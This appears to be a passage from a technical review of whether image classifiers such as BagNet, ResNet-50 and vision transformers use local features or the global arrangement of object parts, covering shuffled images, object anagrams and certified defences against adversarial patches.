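Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in preference for texture. They compare three columns of the table. The standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy on the 3 by 3 grid, which breaks up the overall form but leaves many parts whole, and 80% after smoothing, which weakens surface patterns. It kept only 28% on the 6 by 6 grid, which cuts through the parts.

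However, shuffling removed shape more thoroughly than smoothing removed texture. Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape remained after each alteration, on a scale where 1 means no change. Shuffling on a 6 by 6 grid reduced the shape score to 0.176, while a nearly identical version of the smoothing filter reduced the texture score only to 0.521. A network that relied equally on both would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle. Stronger smoothing would not solve this problem, because their tests of other filters showed that it also blurs contours. They acknowledge that smoothing leaves some texture.

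Differences between classes give better support for their conclusion. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50's relative accuracy averaged 0.24 on images shuffled in a 6 by 6 grid and 0.62 on smoothed images, and 88% of classes lost more accuracy from shuffling than from smoothing. Shuffling reduced accuracy unusually little for classes such as corn, zebra, spider's web, guacamole and stone wall, which all have a repeating pattern that survives in small tiles. For most other classes, the surface pattern in the tiles was apparently not enough to keep accuracy high.

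The paper also criticises the cue-conflict experiment, in which Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Burgert and colleagues object to the forced choice between two cues. A network may follow the more conspicuous cue in a conflict even if it depends on the other in ordinary photographs, and the experiment leaves out colour altogether. They also find three faults in how Geirhos and colleagues carried it out:

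- The "texture" images contain more than texture. In one example, a boat filled with the texture of chairs still shows parts of chairs, so a network that answers "chair" may be using local shape.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object. A network that pools evidence over the whole image then receives evidence for the texture class from nearly every location, but evidence for the shape class only from around the object.
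- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the silhouettes of the categories, which may have prompted them to look for shapes.

BagNet shows how much the second fault could matter. If every patch with texture and every patch with a piece of outline contributed equally strong evidence, its answer on these artificial images would depend on which cue filled more patches.

These faults make the networks' results harder to interpret, but they do not remove the difference between networks and people. Both saw the same background texture, and people still chose the shape far more often. The silhouette icons could have widened this gap of more than 50 points, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. The gap was also large on the shuffled images, at least for the standard ResNet-50, and in that experiment people chose from written names instead of icons.

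Resolving the dispute between texture and local shape would not show whether ordinary networks work like BagNet. A 33-pixel patch can hold either a piece of fur or an eye, so a network that relied on local shape could still be a bag of local features. Burgert and colleagues' conclusion is about the kind of local evidence networks use. Shuffling can show whether networks also use the arrangement of that evidence, but only if the cuts do little damage by themselves.

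### The damage done by seams

A shuffled photograph has seams where unrelated tiles meet. The patches that lie across them change, so even BagNet can change its answer.

It is simple to calculate how many patches escape. Suppose an experimenter cuts a photograph 224 pixels wide into g tiles per side, and a patch is q pixels wide. In one direction, the patch can start at 224 − (q − 1) places without leaving the photograph. Within a tile of t pixels it can start at t − (q − 1) places. The g tiles together are 224 pixels wide, so the patch avoids every seam at 224 − g(q − 1) places. The same holds in the other direction, which gives

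share without a seam = [(224 − g(q − 1)) / (224 − (q − 1))]²

When the patch is wider than a tile, the share is zero.

| Patch width | 3 by 3 grid | 4 by 4 grid | 6 by 6 grid | 8 by 8 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 86% | 79% | 66% | 55% |
| 17 pixels | 72% | 59% | 38% | 21% |
| 33 pixels | 44% | 25% | 3% | 0% |
| 65 pixels | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On a 6 by 6 grid, 560 of BagNet-33's 576 patches contain a seam and so mix pieces of two or more tiles. If BagNet-33 failed on such images, the loss of the original arrangement could not be the reason, because the network never uses arrangement over distances greater than a patch. An ordinary network with features at least as wide would also mix tiles, so the standard ResNet-50's drop to 0.276 is compatible with a bag-of-features strategy.

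Neither Brendel and Bethge nor Burgert and colleagues tested BagNet on shuffled images, although it would be the natural baseline. Any accuracy BagNet lost would be due to the seams and the mixed patches they create. If ResNet-50 lost much more accuracy than a BagNet with features of similar width, that would be some evidence that ResNet-50 uses the arrangement of parts. A similar loss would not be evidence either way.

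Burgert and colleagues ran a different control, in which they copied the two-pixel-wide lines along the tile seams from a shuffled photograph onto the intact one. This adds a grid of foreign pixels but leaves every tile in place.

| Network | Grid | Lines only | Full shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 4 by 4 | 0.809 | 0.548 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 8 by 8 | 0.540 | 0.069 |
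| ResNet-50, modern training | 4 by 4 | 0.870 | 0.837 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 8 by 8 | 0.554 | 0.344 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 4 by 4 | 0.957 | 0.859 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 8 by 8 | 0.911 | 0.347 |

They correctly conclude that the lines alone do not explain the effect of shuffling, but the lines do explain much of it in some networks. On the 8 by 8 grid, the lines account for about half of the standard ResNet-50's accuracy loss and about two thirds of the modern one's, compared with a seventh of ConvNeXtV2's. The control also leaves out part of the damage. In a real shuffle, a patch that crosses a seam contains half of one tile and half of another, whereas in the control it contains the original content with a thin line through it. The difference between the two columns therefore includes damage to local features as well as the loss of arrangement.

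Training can make a network less sensitive to seams. CutMix, a common way of altering training images, pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, creating straight seams between unrelated contents. Burgert and colleagues list CutMix in the training recipes of eight of their 12 networks. Those eight kept between 0.437 and 0.758 of their accuracy on the 6 by 6 grid, while the other four kept between 0.217 and 0.423. This is only a correlation, because the networks differ in many other ways and Burgert and colleagues pieced the recipes together from papers, code and model descriptions. But modern training may have improved ResNet-50's results by teaching it to ignore seams, rather than by making it rely less on local shape. Burgert and colleagues mention the resemblance between shuffling and such training methods among their limitations.

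### Transformers and tiles that match their tokens

Vision transformers avoid much of the seam problem because their tokens do not overlap. If every tile consists of whole tokens, shuffling moves the tokens without changing the pixels inside them. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) saw this effect in an early comparison, *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*. On shuffled images, DeiT transformers kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks, and accuracy was highest when each shuffled tile was exactly one of the 196 tokens. If accuracy depended only on how finely the image was cut, this 14 by 14 grid should have been harder than the coarser grids.

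Shuffling whole tokens would not affect a transformer without position embeddings, such as the one Nguyen and colleagues trained. Naseer and colleagues also found that a transformer without position embeddings was less sensitive to shuffling than the usual version. Transformers with position embeddings do lose accuracy, because moving whole tokens has the same effect as shuffling the position embeddings.

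*Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that ViT-B scored 84.1% on intact photographs across all 1,000 classes. It still scored 57.8% when the photographs were shuffled in 32-pixel tiles, each made of four whole tokens. With 24-pixel tiles, it scored 32.9% and a comparable convolutional network scored 9.2%. The 24-pixel tiles cut through every third row and every third column of the 16-pixel tokens, leaving only four ninths of the tokens whole. This damage may not account for the entire drop from 57.8% to 32.9%, because smaller tiles also break up the picture more. Qin and colleagues attribute the transformer's high confidence on shuffled images partly to its non-overlapping tokens.

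Burgert and colleagues' 6 by 6 grid leaves roughly half of a transformer's 16-pixel tokens uncut, but only 3% of 33-pixel patches. A transformer could therefore do better than a convolutional network on the same shuffled images even if it relies just as much on how the parts are arranged.

The two 2021 groups interpret similar results in opposite ways. Naseer and colleagues count tolerance of shuffling as robustness and attribute it to attention, which lets a network adjust which parts of an image it uses for each image. Qin and colleagues consider it a weakness, because the network confidently classifies images in which, they say, people cannot recognise the object. They did not test people, and they cut their images into much finer grids than Burgert and colleagues did, so the human results on 37-pixel tiles neither confirm nor refute their claim.

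Qin and colleagues also trained a ViT-B on shuffled images only. It scored 79.1% on intact photographs, 5 points below the network with normal training. Like BagNet's accuracy, this result is evidence about what the task requires. A network can learn to classify ImageNet quite well from images whose large-scale arrangement is random. The model is much less restricted than BagNet, however, because it can compare distant tokens and each tile keeps its internal structure. On ImageNet-R, a collection of cartoons, paintings and other artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, it scored 17 points below the normally trained network. Arrangement may therefore help more when the surface appearance of objects changes.

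### Interpreting survival and collapse

The standard ResNet-50's score of 0.832 on the shuffled 3 by 3 grid shows that it can recognise most of these photographs without the original arrangement of the tiles, which are 75 pixels wide. Seams between tiles normally make recognition harder, so the true share of photographs it can recognise without that arrangement may be higher. But each tile is more than twice as wide as a BagNet-33 patch and can hold a whole face or wheel.

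A network that stays accurate on scrambled images may still use the arrangement of parts when it sees an intact photograph. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy on the 3 by 3 grid, yet nobody concludes that they ignore global shape. When one cue is missing they use another, and a network could do the same. VGG-16's result on texturised images and ResNet-50's on coarse grids show only that local cues are often enough for these networks.

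A collapse in accuracy on scrambled images is hard to interpret, because networks can also fail on unusual images whose parts are in the right places. Naseer and colleagues blacked out half of the 16-pixel squares in each photograph. ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 0.1%, or chance level, while a DeiT of similar size still scored 70%. They also shrank each photograph to 128 by 128 pixels and put it in a corner of a black frame. All the parts were present and in the right order, yet ResNet-50 scored only 5.4% on average, compared with 62.9% for the DeiT. If black squares or a black frame can lower ResNet-50's accuracy this much, the artificial edges in a shuffled image may do so too.

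A network can even learn to fail on shuffled images while otherwise changing little. Qin and colleagues trained transformers to give all classes equal probability whenever the tiles were out of order. Accuracy on shuffled images dropped almost to chance, but accuracy on intact photographs stayed about the same, at 84.5% compared with 84.4% for one pair of models. On the cue-conflict images, the share of texture answers fell only from 57.5% to 56.4%. These transformers may have learned to detect the seams between tiles. Someone who knew only their scores on shuffled images might wrongly conclude that they had come to depend on global shape.

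A cleaner test of arrangement would use the same tiles, with the same kinds of seams, to make two images that show different objects. A network would then have to use the tiles' arrangement to name both objects correctly.

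## Images that can be told apart only by the arrangement of their parts

Doshi and colleagues made pairs of images that they call object anagrams. Both images in a pair use the same 16 square tiles, arranged to show different objects, such as a wolf and an elephant. The group tested 86 trained networks, including the three BagNets, on these pairs.

### Making two animals from 16 tiles

The pictures come from a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise from images. It starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a text prompt. To get two animals from one set of tiles, Doshi and colleagues gave it two prompts at once:

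1. Start from an image of random noise and choose a random rearrangement of its 4 by 4 grid of tiles.
2. Let the model estimate the noise in the image, with a prompt that describes a wolf.
3. Rearrange the tiles and let the model estimate the noise again, with a prompt that describes an elephant.
4. Move the tiles of the second estimate back to their original places, add it to the first, and use the sum to remove a little noise from the image.
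5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the noise is gone.

If z is the noisy image and π the rearrangement, the sum in step 4 is

ε = ε(z, wolf) + π⁻¹[ε(π(z), elephant)]

Each step therefore pushes the same pixels towards a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. The model does this at 64 by 64 pixels. A second round of diffusion then enlarges the result to 256 by 256, which makes each tile 64 pixels wide. All prompts ask for a painting in simple black paint on a grey background, so colour and scenery provide few clues to the subject.

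There are nine categories: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. The set has 72 pairs, the number of ways to choose two different animals in order (9 × 8). To get an answer from an ImageNet classifier, Doshi and colleagues took the highest logit among the ImageNet classes in each category (the four kinds of bear, for example) and chose the category with the highest value.

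The Configural Shape Score (CSS) is the share of pairs for which a model names both animals correctly:

CSS = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(xᵢ′) = yᵢ′]

Here xᵢ and xᵢ′ are the two pictures of pair i, yᵢ and yᵢ′ are their categories, f is the model's answer, and the bracket is 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. A model guessing at random gets both right with probability 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or about 1.2%, less than one pair in 72.

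### Why an additive, order-blind model scores zero

Suppose that a model is additive and order-blind, and that none of its image patches crosses a tile border. We can then add up the evidence for class c within each tile k:

E(k, c) = Σₚ w(c) · f(xₚ), over all patches p inside tile k

The logit is the sum over the tiles divided by the number of patches:

ℓ(c) = (1/N) [E(1, c) + E(2, c) + … + E(16, c)]

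Each E(k, c) depends only on the pixels of its tile. Rearranging the tiles changes the order of the 16 terms but not their sum, so the model gives both pictures the same logits and the same answer. Since the pictures show different animals, that answer is wrong for at least one of them, so the model fails on every pair and its score is exactly zero.

The proof doesn't need additivity, because any function that ignores the order of the tiles gives both pictures the same answer. A vision transformer without position embeddings would also score zero, provided that no token crosses a tile border. It might still work out the arrangement of an ordinary photograph from the content of its pieces, but the pieces of an anagram fit together well in two ways, so they don't determine which picture the viewer sees.

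In practice the proof holds only approximately, because Doshi and colleagues cropped every picture to its central 224 by 224 pixels before testing. This removes a strip 16 pixels wide from each side. The four central tiles stay whole, the four corner tiles lose 44% of their area, and the other eight lose 25%. A tile in the corner of the wolf may be in the middle of the elephant, so the two cropped pictures no longer contain exactly the same pixels, and even a strictly order-blind model could give different answers for them.

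### BagNet and the seams

BagNet's patches cross tile borders. The pixels on either side of a border differ between the two pictures because different tiles meet there. In principle, BagNet could name both animals from these borders, for instance if an ear appeared only where two particular tiles met. Doshi and colleagues call this strategy "border hacking" and used BagNet to test whether it works.

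The BagNets got very few of the 72 pairs right. BagNet-9 scored 2.78% (two pairs), BagNet-17 1.38% (one pair) and BagNet-33 5.5% (four pairs). Random guessing would get four or more pairs right only about 1% of the time, so the seams or the cropping may help BagNet-33 a little. But three quarters of its patches contain a seam, and it still fails on 68 pairs. Features up to 33 pixels wide at the seams are evidently not enough to tell most pairs apart, at least for a network that learned its features from ImageNet photographs.

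BagNet could also fail because it does not recognise animals in black paint. Doshi and colleagues reply that even models with low scores can classify single anagram pictures, but they do not report how often BagNet does. If BagNet-33 usually named one animal of each pair, its low score would be due to the arrangement, but if it usually named neither, the unfamiliar style would be enough to explain the score.

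BagNet's failure also leaves open the possibility that a bag of larger features would succeed. A feature 100 pixels wide can cover parts of four tiles and might show an entire head in one picture and a meaningless mixture in the other. A model that added up such features could score well without relating the head to the legs. A high score is therefore evidence that a network relates parts across tile borders, but not that it uses the shape of the whole animal.

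### Similar ImageNet accuracy, different scores

The scores vary widely among networks that classify ImageNet well. SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, like CLIP, are vision transformers trained to match images with text. The number after the slash in a model's name is the width of its tokens in pixels.

| Model | Training | CSS | Pairs out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | ImageNet labels | 5.5% | 4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 16.67% | 12 |
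| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 23.61% | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | images without labels | 61.11% | 44 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images with text | 77.78% | 56 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | images with text | 77.78% | 56 |

ViT-B/16 and SigLIP have almost the same top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, 76.35% and 74.96%, but SigLIP solved more than three times as many anagrams. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a network can use the arrangement of parts. This agrees with BagNet's result, since training for accuracy only weakly favors an ability that the task hardly requires.

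For comparison, Doshi and colleagues showed people all 144 pictures in random order, each for three quarters of a second, followed by half a second of noise. The participants then chose among nine icons. The paper plots the human score as a line in a graph without stating its value, and describes the best models as approaching it.

The middle of the range is harder to interpret than the top, because 1/81 is too low a baseline for a model that recognises pieces of animals. If a network could use the tiles to narrow each image down to the pair's two animals, such as a wolf and an elephant, but chose between them based on something irrelevant, such as the cropping, it would name both correctly in a quarter of the pairs, or 18 out of 72. ResNet-50's 12 pairs and ViT-B/16's 17 are thus compatible with no useful knowledge of the arrangement, while DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP score far above 18.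 Counting the pairs in which a network swaps the two animals would help test this, since a network that was only guessing between them would swap them as often as it got both right.

Part of the 54-point gap may also come from advantages SigLIP has that are unrelated to arrangement. SigLIP probably saw many more paintings in training than a network that learned from ImageNet photographs, and it chose among descriptions of the categories, while ViT-B/16's answer came from the logits of specific breeds and species.

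Chance cannot explain the gap. With 72 pairs, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 11 points in either direction, which is too wide to rank models with similar scores but far smaller than the gap. Doshi and colleagues later made 1,440 pairs and retested all 86 networks, and the new scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the old ones. The larger set removes the doubt about sample size but not the doubt about unusual images, because it uses the same style of painting.

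### Shape bias is a different measure

A network's shape bias is its share of shape answers in Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict experiment. Doshi and colleagues found that three training methods raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the CSS: training on photographs in the style of paintings, training on adversarial examples, and letting only the most active units in each layer pass on their signals.

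The reason may be that shape bias is relative. A network that becomes worse at recognising texture gives fewer texture answers, so its shape bias rises even if it recognises shapes no better. Ignoring texture doesn't help on an anagram, because both pictures have the same texture. Across all 86 networks the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variance in the other.

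Doshi and colleagues also tested the networks on cue-conflict images with the background texture removed. Shape bias rose substantially in most networks, by roughly as much as training on painting styles had raised it on the original images. Since the shape of the object had not changed, this supports Burgert and colleagues' objection that background texture distorts the measure.

The CSS also predicts some other abilities better than shape bias does. It had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on noisy images, compared with 0.62 for shape bias, and of 0.76 with reliance on the object instead of the background, compared with 0.32. The networks differ in size, training data and objective, so these correlations do not show that sensitivity to arrangement makes a network robust.

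### Restricting attention in DINOv2

A vision transformer can relate distant parts of an image only through attention, so Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in DINOv2-B/14, which divides an image into 16 by 16 tokens. In one layer at a time, they let each token draw only on tokens within one or two steps of it, counting horizontal and vertical steps, or only on tokens farther away. Neither restriction applied to the class token, an extra vector that belongs to no location and collects information for the classifier.

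When tokens in the middle layers could draw only on their neighbours, the CSS dropped sharply and the class token changed a great deal. When they could draw only on tokens farther away, almost nothing changed. Restrictions in the early and late layers did less damage. Doshi and colleagues infer that the early layers describe each token mostly by itself, the middle layers reinterpret it using distant tokens, and the late layers collect the results. ViT-B/16, which had a much lower CSS, depended less on distant tokens.

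However, the two restrictions remove very different amounts of the image. Of the 256 tokens in the grid, 13 are within two steps of a token in the middle, counting the token itself. Allowing only these 13 cuts off 95% of the image, while excluding them cuts off 5%. The network might lose accuracy under the first restriction simply because it has so few tokens to draw on. A fairer comparison would allow 13 nearby tokens in one condition and 13 distant ones in the other.

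Some "distant" tokens are also fairly close together. Tokens three steps apart can have centres separated by only 31 pixels, and a tile is 64 pixels wide. The restriction therefore cuts some connections within a single tile, which looks the same in both pictures apart from the cropping. The experiment shows that DINOv2 needs information from beyond each token's immediate neighbourhood, but a radius of at least one tile would test more directly whether it needs information from other tiles.

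Deeper networks could compensate for a restriction in one layer, so Doshi and colleagues also restricted all layers before or after a given one in four sizes of DINOv2. The class token again changed most when the restriction included the middle layers. In the conference abstract *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) add that position information stays intact into deeper layers in high-scoring models, while the description of each token's content takes in more of its surroundings.

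The way a transformer encodes position matters too. Doshi and colleagues compared the standard ViT-B/16, which has learned position embeddings, with five supervised variants:

| Position encoding in ViT-B/16 | CSS |
|---|---|
| Learned embedding for each location | 23.61% |
| Relative positions | 38.89% |
| Rotary | 51.38% |
| Rotary and learned embedding | 51.38% |
| Mixed rotary | 48.61% |
| Mixed rotary and learned embedding | 52.77% |

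Models with encodings that represent the distance and direction between two tokens thus scored higher, although differences in training may have contributed. Four of the supervised vision transformers in the table solved about half the pairs, which conflicts with the claim in *When Models See Wholes* that such models fail at the task.

One interpretation of Mannes and colleagues' experiments is that supervised transformers use location mainly to join contours across neighbouring tokens. The standard model's low score is consistent with this interpretation.

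Doshi and colleagues think that the training objective explains most of the differences between models. DINOv2 trains one network on small crops to match the output of another that sees larger crops of the same photograph, which they believe rewards relating local parts to the whole. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the high-scoring models also learned from much larger image collections. There is also evidence against it. Chen and colleagues found that VICReg, whose objective also rewards agreement between crops, represents a photograph roughly as an average of its patches. Training otherwise identical networks on the same photographs, with and without such an objective, would show whether the objective is responsible.

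### Same tiles or same animal

Restricting attention works only in networks that have attention. To include convolutional networks, Doshi and colleagues measured how similarly each layer represents two pictures. They used 60 pairs of each of three kinds:

| Example | Tiles | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and elephant from one anagram | same | different |
| Wolf and elephant from different anagrams | different | different |
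| Two wolves from different anagrams | different | same |

The two images from one anagram should be the most similar pair if a layer mainly represents the pieces, and the two wolves should be if it mainly represents the animal.

In the early layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, pictures were more similar if they shared tiles. Just past the middle of the network, pictures of the same animal began to resemble each other, and by the final layers sharing tiles made no difference. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same tiles were the most similar in every layer, and showing the same animal added only slightly to similarity at the end of the network.

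Across the 86 networks, those with higher CSS also had last layers that depended less on shared tiles (a correlation of −0.70) and more on the animal (0.80). This relationship is partly guaranteed, since a network can't classify both animals of an anagram correctly unless its last layer separates them. The analysis is more informative about where in the network the separation arises. In EVA-CLIP, it arises at about the same depth as the layers that matter most in DINOv2.

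### Rearranged silhouettes

Anagrams test whether a network can use arrangement when it has no other cue. *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape* (Baker and Elder, 2022) tests whether a network detects a wrong arrangement. Baker and Elder cut silhouettes of animals in half horizontally, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves. The resulting "Frankensteins" keep most of the local contours but have the wrong overall form. These figures confused people but not the convolutional networks, according to EEDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don't Match Human Visual Processing*.

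A bag of local features would behave as these networks did, because most patches along the contour are unchanged except for mirroring, and training often includes mirrored photographs. But the test has weaknesses. Doshi and colleagues point out that flipping half of a symmetrical animal changes nothing, and that plain black shapes can hide small differences in configuration. The networks might also use arrangement in photographs, which contain much more information than silhouettes.

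Convolutional networks can learn to use configuration if their task calls for it. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* reports that two networks trained to recognise faces, an Inception and a ResNet, detected changes in both the layout of a face and its features. All faces have the same parts, so layout is more useful for telling people apart than for telling apart objects whose parts differ. Jang, Sinha and Boix (2025) also studied what networks can learn, and as the title of *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition in neural networks* suggests, they regard sensitivity to configuration as a strategy that makes recognition more robust. Doshi and colleagues place this work among studies that typically use synthetic images or extra training, and so show what an architecture can do rather than what it learns from ordinary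 training.

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that most of the transformers it tested represented which side of a contour belongs to the object and which to the background. In several of them, randomising the textures made no difference. They included supervised models and models trained without labels or with text, so some use of shape is common to all three kinds of training. However, a short stretch of contour can reveal which side is the object, for example by its curvature, so a model can make this distinction without using the global shape that anagrams are meant to test.

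### Scrambling features instead of pixels

All these images differ from ordinary photographs. In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023) avoided creating seams by keeping the photographs intact and rearranging the features inside the network. They first trained networks whose final features had receptive fields 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels wide, following BagNet's design. They then froze each network and trained a second one on its features, using windows that combine neighbouring locations. One version of the second network received the features in their proper places, and another received them in a random order. To check whether extra layers alone would raise accuracy, they also trained a version with only 1 by 1 windows.

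If a task needs only a bag of local features, the second network should add little, and scrambling should do little harm. Farahat and colleagues found that combining features across locations raised accuracy a great deal on Sketchy, a collection of line drawings in 125 classes, when the first network had small receptive fields. It helped relatively little on ImageNet and a collection of animal photographs. The arrangement of lines matters more in drawings because they have no surface texture and a short piece of line could belong to almost anything.

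Farahat and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks can use fairly long-range spatial relations, but only up to an intermediate scale, and that within ImageNet the strategy varies from class to class. Their comparison with training on scrambled features is limited because they drew the random order once and used it for every image. The information about arrangement was therefore still there, as in the shared rearrangements that Mixer handled without loss. The second network's small benefit on ImageNet does not depend on this fixed order, and it is consistent with BagNet's high accuracy there.

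## Certified defences against adversarial patches

BagNet's small image patches limit what it can recognise, but they also mean that an attacker who controls a small region of a photograph can change only the features whose image patches overlap that region. Since 2020, security researchers have used this limit to build classifiers whose answers provably survive such an attack. The first ones lost a lot of accuracy to get this guarantee, and later ones avoided most of that loss by no longer using small image patches.

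### The attack and the guarantee

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that an attacker may fill with any pixels in order to change the classification. Brown and colleagues demonstrated the first trained one in 2017, according to Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*. The attacked image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

Here x is the original photograph, δ holds the attacker's pixels, m is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. To make a pattern that works on many photographs, the attacker pastes it into them at random places, sizes and angles, and adjusts its pixels step by step to raise the probability of the wrong class. The attacker can then print the pattern on a sticker and put it next to an object. Metzen and Yatsura (2021) point out in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch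 Attacks on Image Classifiers* that one such pattern could work against a whole fleet of cars with the same recognition software.

Early defences tried to find the suspicious region and smooth or remove it, but attackers who knew how a defence worked could easily get around it. A certified defence instead proves, for a particular image, that no adversarial patch up to a stated size can change the answer, wherever it lies and whatever it shows. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the defence classifies correctly and for which this proof succeeds, so no attack within the stated limits can push accuracy below it. When the proof fails for an image, an attack may or may not exist.

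### How many features an adversarial patch can reach

The last layer of a convolutional network is a grid of positions, here called cells, and each cell holds one feature vector. In BagNet, each cell depends on a single image patch. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, give a formula for the largest number of cells per side that an adversarial patch can alter:

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

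Here p is the width of the adversarial patch, r the width of the receptive field and s the distance between neighbouring receptive fields, all in pixels. The brackets mean rounding up.

The formula follows from a count along one side of the image. If the adversarial patch covers pixels a to a + p − 1, a receptive field covering pixels i to i + r − 1 overlaps it when i lies between a − r + 1 and a + p − 1. That range contains p + r − 1 pixels. Receptive fields start only at every s-th pixel, so at most (p + r − 1) / s of them, rounded up, start within the range.

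An adversarial patch 32 pixels wide covers 2% of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. Its reach depends heavily on the network:

| Network | Receptive field | Grid of cells | Cells within reach | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 27 by 27 | 5 by 5 | 3% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 26 by 26 | 6 by 6 | 5% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 24 by 24 | 8 by 8 | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | 483 pixels | 7 by 7 | 7 by 7 | 100% |

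In BagNet-17, a patch 32 pixels wide can affect at most (32 + 17 − 1) / 8 = 6 feature-map cells along each axis. ResNet-50's receptive fields are more than twice as wide as the photograph, so every pixel can affect every cell.

A cell whose receptive field overlaps the patch may change little, because features depend most on the centre of their receptive field. Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with adversarial patches that covered 3% of the pixels. They applied the network's classifier to each cell separately and found that the attack raised the share of misclassified cells from 59.9% to 84.4%. Although the attack changed the classification of only about a quarter of the cells, the network misclassified 99.9% of the photographs.

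### Why a plain BagNet is unsafe

The attack on ResNet-50 succeeded so often partly because it produced extremely large evidence for the wrong class in some cells, and a few extreme values can dominate an average. BagNet averages its cells in the same way. If BagNet-17 gives "tench" an average logit 5 points above that of any other class, the lead summed over 676 cells is 3,380 points. An attacker who controls 36 cells can overturn that lead by shifting the difference between two classes by an average of 94 points in each. The architecture doesn't prevent this, because it sets no useful limit on the evidence from one cell. A small receptive field keeps the patch from affecting most cells, but a defence also has to limit how much each cell can contribute.

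The simplest restriction is to clip the evidence of every cell to the range from 0 to 1 before adding it up. Let T(A) be the total for the winning class A, T(B) the total for another class B, and k the number of cells the attacker can alter. At worst, the attacker lowers the evidence for A from 1 to 0 in all k cells and raises the evidence for B from 0 to 1 in the same cells. The new totals then satisfy

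T′(A) − T′(B) ≥ T(A) − T(B) − 2k

Suppose each image patch gives every class between 0 and 1 point, and an adversarial patch can overlap at most k image patches. The attack can then lower the top class's score by at most k and raise another class's score by at most k, so the prediction cannot change if the top class leads every other class by more than 2k. For a 32-pixel adversarial patch, k is 36 in BagNet-17, which requires a lead of more than 72 out of 676 points. In BagNet-33, k is 64, and the lead must exceed 128 out of 576. Wider image patches usually make the classifier more accurate, but they also raise the lead that the proof requires.

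This certificate is stricter than necessary because it assumes that the attacker can pick the k most damaging cells anywhere in the image. In fact the cells within reach lie side by side. Xiang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a row of 11 cells that vote C (correct) or W (wrong):

C C W C C W C C W C C

The correct class leads by 8 votes to 3. If the attacker can alter three cells, the certificate requires a lead of more than 6, so it fails with a lead of 5. But any three neighbouring cells include one that is already wrong, so the attacker can flip only two correct votes, and the correct class still wins by 6 to 5.

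Metzen and Yatsura turn this observation into a second certificate. It holds if, for every possible patch location, the winning class leads by more than k among the cells the patch cannot reach. In the example, the other eight cells always split 6 to 2, so the lead is 4, which exceeds k = 3. On the same network, this certificate covered about 3 percentage points more images than the one that requires a lead of 2k.

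### Clipped BagNet and BagCert

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues introduced clipped BagNet in 2020. It passes the evidence u of each cell through the function tanh(0.05u − 1), whose values lie between −1 and 1. Evidence of 20 becomes 0, 40 becomes 0.76, and 94 becomes just under 1, so a few extreme cells can no longer outweigh all the others. If a patch alters k cells, they can together give a wrong class an advantage of at most 2k, so the patch cannot change the answer if the unaffected cells give the winner a lead of more than 2k.

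Xiang and colleagues measured this defence on ImageNet. Its top-1 accuracy was 49.5% on clean (unattacked) images, but its certified accuracy against a 2% adversarial patch was only 7.1%. One reason is that the network was not trained with the clipping or the certificate in mind. BagNet learns to make the average over all cells correct, and the correct class may win by only a small lead over the other classes, or because of a few cells whose evidence exceeds the clipping limit.

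Metzen and Yatsura's defence, BagCert, trains a BagNet-like network directly for certification. Each cell scores each class 1 if its evidence for that class is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Brendel and Bethge tested BagNet with similar binary heatmaps, but BagCert also uses binary scores during training. Because the step from 0 to 1 is flat everywhere except at the jump, it gives no useful gradient. BagCert therefore computes its scores with the step but replaces it with a smooth S-shaped curve when calculating weight updates. The training objective rewards a lead for the correct class that is large enough to certify the prediction across a range of patch sizes.

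On CIFAR-10, BagCert reached 86% clean accuracy and 60% certified accuracy against adversarial patches of 5 by 5 pixels, which cover 2.4% of the image. Xiang and colleagues tested clipped BagNet with patches of the same size and measured almost the same clean accuracy, 84.2%, but only 9.3% certified accuracy. A network can therefore learn to score the correct class well above the others with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

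### Robust masking

Clipping still counts the attacker's cells. PatchGuard tries to remove them, in four steps:

1. For each class, set negative evidence to zero.
2. Slide a window over the heatmap of that class and find the position with the most evidence. The window is as large as the area the attacker can reach, 6 by 6 cells for BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel adversarial patch.
3. Delete the evidence in that window and add up the rest.
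4. Choose the class with the highest remaining total.

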